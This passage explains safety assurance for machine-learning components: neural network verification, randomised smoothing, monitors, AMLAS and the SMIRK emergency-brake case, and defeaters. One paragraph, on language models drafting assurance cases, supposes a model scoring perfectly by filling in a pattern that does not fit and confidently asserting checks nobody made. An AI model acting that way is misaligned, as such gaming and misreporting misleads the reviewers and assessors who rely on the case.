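Linear bounds keep more information because the verifier stores each value as a linear formula in *x*, so it can cancel *x* − *x* and get 0. But it can't write the ReLU exactly this way when *x* may be positive or negative. The ReLU, a function used in most of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For *x* between −1 and 1, the verifier can enclose ReLU(*x*) between two straight lines, *x*/2 below and (*x* + 1)/2 above. If two neurons both compute ReLU(*x*) and the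 next layer subtracts one from the other, the bounds on the difference are −0.5 and 0.5, although the true difference is 0.

Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* removes this error. Both neurons return *x* when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, so their difference is always exactly 0. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits any case it can't settle, and repeats.

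| Method | Bounds on ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0 |

Interval and linear bounds alone are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a property that is true. They are still sound, so if they produce a proof, the property holds (assuming the software has no bugs). A complete method will always find either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because nothing is left to approximate once the verifier has split on every neuron. However, splitting on 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

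### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Constraint solving is another complete method. The verifier encodes the network and the negation of the desired property as a set of equations and inequalities, then looks for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The 45 networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Together they replaced a 2 GB lookup table with less than 3 MB of data. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests give little evidence of what a network does between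 the tested points.

Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs for as long as it can, and often needs to split only about 10% of them. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, which Katz and colleagues planned to fix by retraining. Checking one property on 41 networks took more than four days of computing, and the checks on four other networks ran out of time.

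### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 round had 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 round had 30 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track in 2026 contained 3,373 checks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%.

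"Settled" includes counterexamples, which made up 1,182 of the 3,164. The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
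| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The ACAS Xu problems that had taken days in 2017 now had a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all of them. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every check on VGG-16, a large image classifier, but some of those checks allowed only a single pixel to change. Even very small transformers, a newer type of network, were hard to verify because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

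These rates also don't measure the share of ordinary images for which a proof is possible, because the organisers of several sets removed the easy images. Results from six networks trained specifically to be provable give a better estimate. One of them classifies small photographs into ten classes with 83.5% accuracy. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both right and robust to changes of up to two brightness levels for 66.0% of 10,000 test images. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, was right on only 57.2% of the images, and its label was provably right and robust on 35.5%. Training for provability can therefore reduce ordinary accuracy a lot.

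Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, compared with the winner's 123. That may be a real advance, but the set's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they had removed most images with known counterexamples. Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, but the chip that runs the network rounds them, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the hardware.

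A safety case that cites a proof therefore needs a side claim that the verifier is correct. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would especially help with tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck settled 3,108 checks in the competition without a recorded error, but that result is test evidence rather than proof that the tool is correct.

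### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier *g* without analysing the network. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs *f* on them, and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to an image tends to have little effect on the result because the added noise is much larger.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much change *g* can tolerate. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and *f* returns the most likely class with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B, the label of *g* stays the same for every change smaller than

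*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

This distance is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64 could alter one value by 163 levels or a thousand values by about 5 levels each. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it would alter each value by less than half a level.

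Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "pedestrian", the 95% lower bound on *p*_A is 0.997, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.37. Doubling the radius would take about 150 million copies, all with the same label.

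The method works with networks of any size, which no competing method did in 2019. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. When the images were not deliberately altered, the smoothed classifiers labelled 67% and 44% of them correctly, respectively. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other researchers have since proved negative results about smoothing, and some have extended it to regions of other shapes.

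The certificate applies to *g*, so the car has to run *g*. SMIRK must process at least ten images a second, so using a thousand noisy copies of each would mean running the detector at least 10,000 times a second.

### Whether the property is the one safety needs

Local robustness requires the label to stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A detector that labelled every image "background" would be perfectly robust but would never detect a person. Even when the original label is correct, the proof covers only a small region around one image.

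The region may also have little to do with conditions on the road, such as fog. One of the 2026 problem sets was designed to be more realistic by including camera movements, and the best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 checks. But the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than any real camera shakes on a moving car.

A more promising approach is to connect the recogniser to a second network that generates images. In another set of checks, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the recogniser has to estimate that distance correctly. The verifier can then work with five meaningful inputs, such as the distance, rather than thousands of pixels. The winner proved 8 of the 21 checks and found counterexamples for 12. These proofs concern something a safety engineer cares about, but they hold only for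 scenes the generator can draw, so the safety case needs evidence that real scenes are among them.

Sometimes engineers write down the wrong property. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. People later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The proof attempt was useful because it led people to re-examine the requirement.

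Even a correct property of the network may not be enough to show that the system is safe. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the network's advice avoids collisions, which also depends on how the aircraft moves. Sasaki (2026) describes a sister competition, part of ARCH-COMP, that addresses this gap with tools that analyse the network together with the vehicle or machine it controls, over time. Analysing a car's brake this way would also require a model of what the camera sees as the car approaches, which is much harder to write as equations than an aircraft's flight path.

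### Explanations as evidence

One can also ask which claim in the safety case an explanation method would support. A common method produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a decision. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the zebra crossing and not the person, an engineer has good reason to doubt that the detector will find people away from crossings, and that one map is enough to start an investigation.

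Heat maps are much weaker support because each one explains a single decision, and people may stop looking for problems once the maps seem sensible. The map also has to reflect what the network does. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work in which averaging over noisy copies of an image made the maps very easy to interpret, but such maps can still be wrong. A simple check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If it hardly changes, it was showing the outlines in the image rather than anything the network had learned.

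For these reasons, explanations are best used to find faults and suggest new tests. An engineer who suspects that the detector relies on crossings to detect people can collect images of people away from crossings and measure the miss rate there. The safety case should then cite that measurement.

### Monitors and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor watches a learned component in operation and triggers a safe response when something seems wrong. Some monitors are simple rules, such as SMIRK's check that a pedestrian is not in mid-air. Others try to detect inputs unlike the training data, because earlier test results may not hold for those inputs.

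The most obvious way to detect an unfamiliar image is to check the network's own confidence, but a network can be very confident about an image of something absent from its training data. Another method compares the network's internal values for the new image with those for the training images. SMIRK uses a third method, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

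In SMIRK's published results, the autoencoder caught about 97% of the detector's false detections but also rejected some real pedestrians. The 97% applies only to the plain shapes used in those tests, and a detection rate for unfamiliar inputs always depends on which ones the tester chose.

False alarms matter too, especially if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine. At ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm about every two seconds, and drivers would not tolerate a car that braked each time. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response.

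### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm only helps if the system has something safe to do next. In the Simplex architecture (no relation to the simplex algorithm that gave Reluplex its name), a complex controller does the work in normal conditions while a simple, trusted one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover. Engineers can then leave the complex controller unproved, as long as they can show three things:

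- the switch notices the danger in time;
- the simple controller keeps the system safe from any state in which it may take over;
- the handover doesn't itself create a hazard.

Formal verification is at its strongest when engineers define a set of safe states and prove that the system, once inside, stays inside. One of the 2026 problem sets contained 12 such checks for standard control tasks. The networks had no more than about 4,000 parameters and six inputs, and the proofs had to cover the whole range of states. The best tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

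Run-time monitors can have little time to act. At 70 km/h, a warning four seconds before impact leaves about 78 metres. If the car needs 50 metres to stop, the monitor and the switch can together take at most 1.4 seconds.

Perception is a harder case because no simple program can reliably recognise pedestrians, which is why a neural network is needed. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an image, the software does nothing. A self-driving car can do better by slowing down whenever its perception is uncertain.

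### Why safeguards must fail independently

If a detector fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and its monitor misses 1 in 100 failures, it is tempting to multiply the two:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is right only if the monitor does as well on the detector's actual failures as it did in whatever test produced the 1 in 100. If it misses 5% of the actual failures, the combined rate is

1/1,000 × 5/100 = 5/100,000

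or 1 in 20,000, five times higher. Neither component has to be worse than its test results suggested. It is enough that they tend to fail in the same encounters.

A modest overlap can cause this. If a tenth of the detector's failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses 41% of them, and it misses only 1% of the rest, then it misses 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5% overall. Developers who tested the monitor only in clear weather would have measured a 1% miss rate and had no reason to suspect that the overall rate was higher.

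SMIRK's detector and its autoencoder are likely to share some weaknesses because they use the same camera and were trained on the same simulated people. Dirt on the lens, for example, affects both. A monitor that relies on a different sensor, such as a radar that detects obstacles, should share fewer weaknesses with the detector, though heavy rain might still affect both.

To measure the overlap directly, the team has to collect real failures of the detector and count how many the monitor catches. By the rule of three, if the monitor catches all of about 300 independent failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%. If the detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 encounters. Deliberately difficult scenarios will produce failures faster, but those failures may not be the kind that happen on the road. A team that can't collect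 enough failures should put a more cautious figure in the safety case. In the worst case, the monitor misses every failure, and the combined failure rate is the detector's 1 in 1,000.

### Keeping the case true in service

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings at one point in time, and both will change. Clothing and traffic change gradually, which engineers call drift. Cameras age, and drivers get used to the brake and may pay less attention. The manufacturer therefore has to keep checking whether the claims in the case are still true.

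A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. This is the main advantage over waiting for crashes, which are too rare to give much warning. For a brake like SMIRK on real roads, a manufacturer might use these:

| Claim or assumption | Possible indicator |
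|---|---|
| The car is used within its operating domain | Share of driving at dusk, in rain or in traffic |
| The radar reports every pedestrian in time | Pedestrians that the camera recorded before the radar reported them |
| The detector rarely misses people | Cases in which the driver braked hard for a pedestrian and the system had not reacted |
| Ghost braking is rare | Emergency braking with nobody ahead, per 100,000 km |
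| Images resemble the training data | Share of images that the monitor rejects |

The threshold has to allow for chance. If the case claims at most one ghost braking per 100,000 km, a fleet that just meets the claim will have about 10 ghost brakings in a million kilometres. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more would do so by chance about 5% of the time. If the true rate had doubled, the alarm would go off about 84% of the time.

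Missed pedestrians are harder to count than ghost braking because the system has no record of a person it failed to detect, so the indicator in the table uses the driver's reaction. It does not count misses in which the driver did not react either, and those are the most dangerous. A manufacturer can partly make up for this by having people label a random sample of recorded images.

After an incident, investigators should find out which claim in the assurance case was false and look for other claims that relied on it. For example, IIHS's finding that two cars did not slow down for a dummy in reflective strips would affect any claim about pedestrians at night and the claim that the test clothing was representative. Until there is a fix, the manufacturer may have to narrow the operating domain or switch the function off.

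The fix will often be to retrain the detector. Retraining invalidates the old test results and every robustness proof, since a proof applies to one set of weights. The monitor's detection rate also becomes doubtful, even if the monitor hasn't changed, because the rate was measured on the old detector's failures and the new detector will fail on different images.

A proof about the simple backup controller still applies to a new version, and so does the hazard analysis if the function and its surroundings haven't changed. Proofs are also more practical to repeat than road tests, because a computer can rerun them without anyone driving. The time limits for all 3,373 checks in the 2026 competition add up to about 132 hours, and a manufacturer could finish them overnight by spreading them over many machines. The manufacturer should also keep every failure from the field as a permanent test, so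 that each new version has to handle the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

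## Argument patterns for learned components

An argument pattern is a reusable template for a safety argument, with placeholders for the details of a particular system. The template can be reused because arguments about different products often have a lot in common. An argument also usually keeps its structure when a manufacturer retrains its detector, even though much of the evidence in the safety case has to be replaced. Kelly introduced argument patterns to safety engineering, taking the idea from software design patterns.

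A very small pattern might consist of the goal "{component} meets {requirement} in {operating domain}", with a slot underneath for test results. To use it, an author replaces each placeholder with specifics, such as SMIRK's detector and its 7% limit on missed pedestrians. GSN has extra symbols to mark the branches of a pattern that the author may repeat, leave out or choose between. A pattern with one goal per hazard, for example, produces two goals for the emergency brake, which has two hazards.

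Odu and colleagues say that writing an assurance case is usually manual, slow and error-prone. A good pattern saves some of this work and reminds the author of steps that earlier teams found necessary. Assessors who know the pattern already understand the case's general structure, so they can concentrate on what is unusual about it. However, a pattern contains no evidence about the new system, and its author could not have known what would be unusual about that system.

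### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's developers built their safety case with AMLAS, a set of argument patterns and a process for using them. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The process has six stages, and in each one developers produce evidence and then fill in a pattern. It involves 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts. AMLAS is mainly intended for models that learn from labelled examples before going into use, especially classifiers.

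| Stage | Activity | Main artefacts | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets these requirements in its defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements and validate these | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results | The measurable requirements are valid, and the model meets them |
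| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; generation log; validation results | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models, test them and select one | Model; development log; internal test results | The way the model was developed is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | Check the model independently against every requirement | Verification results; verification log | The model meets each requirement on inputs not used in development |
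| 6. Model deployment | Install the model in the system and test the two together | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | The component still meets its allocated requirements in the system, and will continue to in operation |

The six arguments form one case. The top claim from scoping splits into two branches, one about development and one about deployment. In the development branch, the author argues that the measurable requirements are valid and that verification shows the model meets each one. The arguments about data and learning attach to the side of this branch as reasons for confidence in the model. This follows Hawkins's 2011 proposal to separate the safety argument from the confidence argument.

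**Scoping** starts with requirements that don't mention machine learning. In the guidance's running example, a component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. If a conventional component can do part of the same job, the requirement on the learned one can be weaker. The pattern assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must show.

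In the **requirements** stage, "correct position" is defined as a measurable limit, such as that the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest possible box. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, and should reflect how much harm each kind of error can do. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much worse than reading it as 30.

Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to validate the requirements. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a component that meets them and observe what happens. SMIRK's developers held a formal review. Simulation might have helped more with their borrowed targets, since they could have simulated a detector that missed exactly 7% of nearby pedestrians, the limit, and seen how many collisions resulted.

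**Data management** produces three separate data sets. Developers train and tune models on the first and test them on the second, but must not see the third, the verification data. This set is meant to make the model fail, so it should include difficult combinations of conditions that a set of typical scenes would lack.

Even a simple task can have thousands of combinations to cover. The guidance gives the example of 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which make 16,856. Developers may leave some out if they can justify the gaps. The quality of the labels also matters. In one medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled its labels by discussion rather than by majority vote.

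During **model learning**, the developers record why they chose one candidate model over another. The choice can depend on what kinds of mistakes a model makes, as well as how many. For example, researchers compared eight specialists with a model that refers patients for eye treatment. The model classed an urgent case as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times.

For **verification**, people who did not build the model check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both. The pattern also includes the goals of showing that the test environment resembles the real one and that any mathematical model used in a proof represents the trained network. The guidance does not develop these goals further, although they are among the hardest to support.

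The **deployment** stage mainly aims to keep the system safe when the model is wrong. For example, a car might use a pedestrian detector that is right on only 80% of images, but act on the majority result from several images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. This advantage shrinks or disappears if errors tend to occur on consecutive images.

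SACE, a companion method from York, covers the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*. Developers begin with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios that can arise in it, work out how the system can operate safely, and derive safety requirements from that. AMLAS then starts from the requirements assigned to a learned component. SACE also covers what happens when the system leaves its operating domain. For a brake like SMIRK, it would include the radar, the car's brakes and the driver, which the published case leaves out.

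### SMIRK, a completed case

SMIRK came out of a two-year project between Swedish research institutes and companies. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone outside the York team that developed it, although that team did give them a workshop. They combined AMLAS with the process in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and found that the two worked well together, with ISO 21448 covering the whole system and AMLAS listing the evidence for the learned parts.

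The brake's sequence of radar, detector, autoencoder, rules and brake signal was simple, but the team had to make many decisions that they could not take from either document. The detector is YOLOv5s, a freely available design with about 7.5 million parameters, which the team trained from scratch in ten passes through the data. To select the best version during training, they replaced the design's default score with a simpler one that an assessor could understand more easily.

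The autoencoder, which rejects unfamiliar images, required more experimentation. At first the team gave it the whole camera image. It showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape, which worked much better for rejecting cones. This may have made it less able to detect that the car had left its operating domain, and the published architecture has no separate check for darkness or fog. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, so the software ignores its output for objects less than 10 metres away.

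The internal test of the detector and autoencoder together used two simulated adults who appeared in neither the training data nor the final test.

| Requirement | Target | Internal test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.015% |
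| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% (specification) or 3% (results) | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | At most 12.7 cm | At most 12.8 cm |

In tests of the whole brake, the component exceeded its target of ten images a second. It took 22 milliseconds for a typical image and 51.6 for the slowest, which is about 19 images a second. The brake also passed when the team repeated its simulated scenarios with every number changed at random by up to 10%.

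Borg and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the correct detections by all images, including 5,880 that showed no pedestrian. Among the images that showed a pedestrian within 80 metres, the component detected the person in 98.0%. Including the empty images also understates the miss rate, which rises from 3.2% to 3.4% without them. Neither correction changes the conclusion, but an assessor would want the calculation to match the wording of the requirement.

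An average can also hide poor performance on one group. When a pedestrian was partly outside the image, the component missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. The team expected this and recorded it in the log of erroneous behaviour, as AMLAS requires, so that engineers working on other parts of a car could allow for it. However, one of the team's robustness requirements is that the component performs as required in all situations within the operating domain. Read strictly, this would also apply the 7% limit to pedestrians partly outside the image.

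Borg and colleagues are frank about what the case does not show:

- They did not systematically analyse how it would carry over to a real car. They expect the requirements to survive better than the work on data and deployment.
- The radar signals were crude. All the simulated people had the same signature and all the other objects had a single simpler one, so better signals might have changed the system tests.
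- They considered the brake alone, whereas a modern car has many assistance systems that may interact.
- They left out deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 does not cover.
- Industry partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The team therefore removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and they accept that this weakens the work.

They evaluated the safety case through workshops and peer review of their paper. This scrutiny is useful, but it differs from assessment by a regulator, who would be accountable for the decision.

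### Burton's causal model

A team can produce all 34 AMLAS artefacts and still not know whether they are good enough. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that published processes and structured cases had not defined detailed criteria for the evidence they required. Machine-learning researchers had developed many measures of individual properties, but it was unclear whether these together demonstrated acceptable safety.

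Burton starts with a contract. Let *A*(*i*) mean that an input *i* satisfies the assumptions about the operating domain, and let *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) mean that the system's output for it satisfies the safety guarantees. Ideally,

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) for every input *i*

Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so in practice the guarantees must hold with at least some minimum probability, given that the assumptions hold. That probability depends on the operational profile, which nobody knows exactly either, so other evidence is needed to infer the true failure rate from a measured one.

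To find that evidence, Burton traces how a failure comes about. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs trigger it, and the model gives a wrong output. If the rest of the system does not compensate, the result is a safety-related failure. Each kind of evidence relates to a particular part of this chain, which gives four categories. SMIRK's false detections in the internal test provide an example of each:

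| Category of evidence | Question | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often does the complete component fail? | 13 false detections in 105,588 images |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | What is the model bad at, and what triggers it? | The detector alone made 444 false detections, mostly of cones and spheres |
| Operation-time measures | What share of the errors does the system catch in use? | The autoencoder removed 97% of them |
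| Design-time measures | What did the developers do about the causes? | They added images of cylinders to the training data |

The categories support each other. The 13 false detections alone would be weak evidence, because they might reflect an easy test. Knowing that cones and spheres cause most of the errors, and that the autoencoder rejects them, gives a reason to expect the same result with more cones and spheres. The causal chain also shows why this reason does not extend to deer, since neither the training data nor the tests contained anything like one.

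SMIRK's autoencoder and rules can only reject detections, so they cannot recover a pedestrian the detector has missed. Burton points out that for some errors there may be no effective measure during operation, which increases the demands on design. One possible remedy is to compare the camera's result with another sensor's. SMIRK's radar has already reported an object when the detector finds no pedestrian, but the software does not act on the disagreement. If it braked at every disagreement, it would also brake for objects that are not pedestrians, such as traffic cones.

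Burton treats assurance as an optimisation problem because of trade-offs like this. The developers set a target for each property of the model and for the share of each type of error that the system must catch. They then measure both, and repeat the process if the argument is still not convincing. For some applications they may have to restrict the operating domain or give up.

AMLAS, a life-cycle pattern, organises evidence by when the team produces it. The causal model adds a link between each piece of evidence and the failures it makes less likely. A team could use both by noting next to each AMLAS artefact which link in the causal chain it addresses. The team could then find causes that still lack evidence, as well as artefacts that may be unnecessary because they address no link.

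Even with the model, it is still hard to judge when the evidence is enough. Burton's last step infers an acceptable failure rate from meeting all the targets. This inference is still inductive, and he wants only to make the "leap of faith" as small as possible. His example, a pedestrian detector for automated driving, leaves the critical numbers blank. He also asks researchers who propose a safety method to show that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures, a much higher standard than improving a score.

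### Patterns for whole systems and newer models

AMLAS and Burton's model both assume that developers know what the component is for. That assumption holds less well for a language model that a company buys and adapts. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues at York, proposes a safety case for the whole system, whether its AI is narrow or general-purpose. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case combines the social, ethical and technical arguments, including those from SACE and AMLAS. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by matching the effort to the risk.

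This breadth makes trade-offs harder to judge. An engineer can compare a missed pedestrian with ghost braking because both injure people, but it is much harder to say how much privacy to give up for a given reduction in injuries. A pattern can usefully ensure that someone writes down a justification for the trade-off, but it can't determine what the trade-off should be.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a larger set of parts for building safety cases. They argue that older safety cases fit modern AI badly because developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training or release, there is often no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model without the system's owner having any say. Their set begins with a classification of what a safety case can contain.

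| Part of the case | Types |
|---|---|
| Claims | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Arguments | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, model-based, operational or field data |

Templates show how to assemble these parts into a case, and four patterns deal with recurring problems. One is for safety arguments that depend on discovering what a model can do. The others are for comparing a system with an existing one when there is no right answer, for models that keep changing, and for decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The classification also includes earlier work on frontier models, such as a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

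Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The comparison pattern might be needed there because nobody has a list of the tenders that deserved to win, so a department might argue instead that the system is no worse than its human evaluators. But Lee and colleagues note that the existing human or automated systems used for such comparisons were often never formally certified. Agreement with human evaluators could mean that the system is fair or that it has the same prejudices, so the argument needs separate evidence that the old process was acceptable.

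Lee and colleagues complain that different organisations use terms such as "robustness claim" for different things, which makes their safety claims hard to compare. Their own classification may not solve this, because they say its categories legitimately overlap, so two teams could still label the same claim differently. A single case study by the designers also cannot show that other people would write better safety cases with the kit. Testing that would require several teams to write cases for the same system, some with the templates and some without, and reviewers to look for gaps without knowing which cases used the templates.

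### Drafting cases with language models

In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Odu, Belle and colleagues used language models to replace the placeholders in argument patterns with details from design documents. They wrote the patterns as formal rules and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, turn them into cases for particular systems. The models could produce cases that followed the patterns, but they handled some of the relationships between elements poorly and did not match human experts. The team recommended using the models to assist a human author.

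Both models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer structural mistakes. But better structure would not show that the pattern suits the system or that the claims are true. If a drafted case is scored by comparing it with the pattern, or with a case an expert wrote from the same pattern, a model could get a perfect score by filling in every box of a pattern that was wrong for the system. It could also write, fluently and confidently, that "the test images cover the operating domain" when nobody had checked the images. Using a model therefore saves time on drafting but not on review, and reviewers may find a polished draft harder to doubt.

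It would be safer to have the model link each statement to the document that supports it and leave the box empty if no document does. The author would then see immediately where evidence is missing.

### Filling in a pattern that does not fit

The main danger of a pattern is that people fill it in without asking whether it suits the system. People made this kind of mistake long before language models did, and the first version of the AMLAS guidance contains a harmless example. Its last activity should include instructions for filling in the deployment argument, but the text repeats the instructions for the verification argument, apparently copied from the stage before.

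SMIRK has more serious problems, even though its developers were unusually careful. They adapted most of its requirements from an earlier system that detected pedestrians at crossings, which was reasonable because it let researchers compare the two systems. But neither that system nor the AMLAS example behind the 93% accuracy target shows what is safe on a country road at 70 km/h.

They also adopted a requirement that the data include the effects of system failures, such as a faulty sensor. They describe scripts that vary the people and objects and how these move, but they don't mention any failures. The requirement appears in the specification and in the table that links data to safety requirements, so a reader who checked only that every row was filled in would miss the problem.

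The clearest case is a requirement that the data contain images both with and without pedestrians. Borg and colleagues write that they included it mainly to match the earlier work and "to preempt related questions by safety assessors". Their development data met it easily. About 2% of the images had no pedestrian, and most of these were empty scenes. Only 0.23% of the data showed a cylinder.

The detector could not tell people from simple shapes until the team added the cylinders as negative examples. The team now lists the lack of variety in its negative examples as one of the project's main lessons, and how to specify such examples for simulated data as an open question. If someone had asked at the start what the detector might mistake for a person on a country road, the requirement would have had to name animals, traffic cones and shadows, and 0.23% of cylinders would not have met it.

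## How much confidence an assurance case warrants

SMIRK's case seemed to satisfy its requirement for images without pedestrians, although the training data contained nothing like a deer or a traffic cone. A reviewer who pointed this out would have raised a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step. The confidence a case deserves depends largely on how hard people have looked for defeaters and how they dealt with those they found.

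### Three kinds of defeater

Someone can doubt a safety claim because it seems false, because the evidence for it seems poor, or because the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate name for each of these kinds of doubt, or defeaters. The invented examples below all concern the claim, based on a test report, that SMIRK's detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

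| Defeater | Target | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | On a test track, the detector misses 15% of nearby dummies | Improve the detector or weaken the claim |
| Undermining | The evidence | A developer had used some of the test images to tune the detector | Repeat the test with new images |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test images show only three people, so the miss rate for other people could be quite different | Test with more people or narrow the claim |

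A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the detector is unsafe. The other two only remove a reason to think it is safe, so the detector may still be safe.

The terms vary between authors. Bloomfield and Rushby used only two kinds in 2020 and counted both poor evidence and a gap between evidence and claim as undercutting.

### Assurance weakeners

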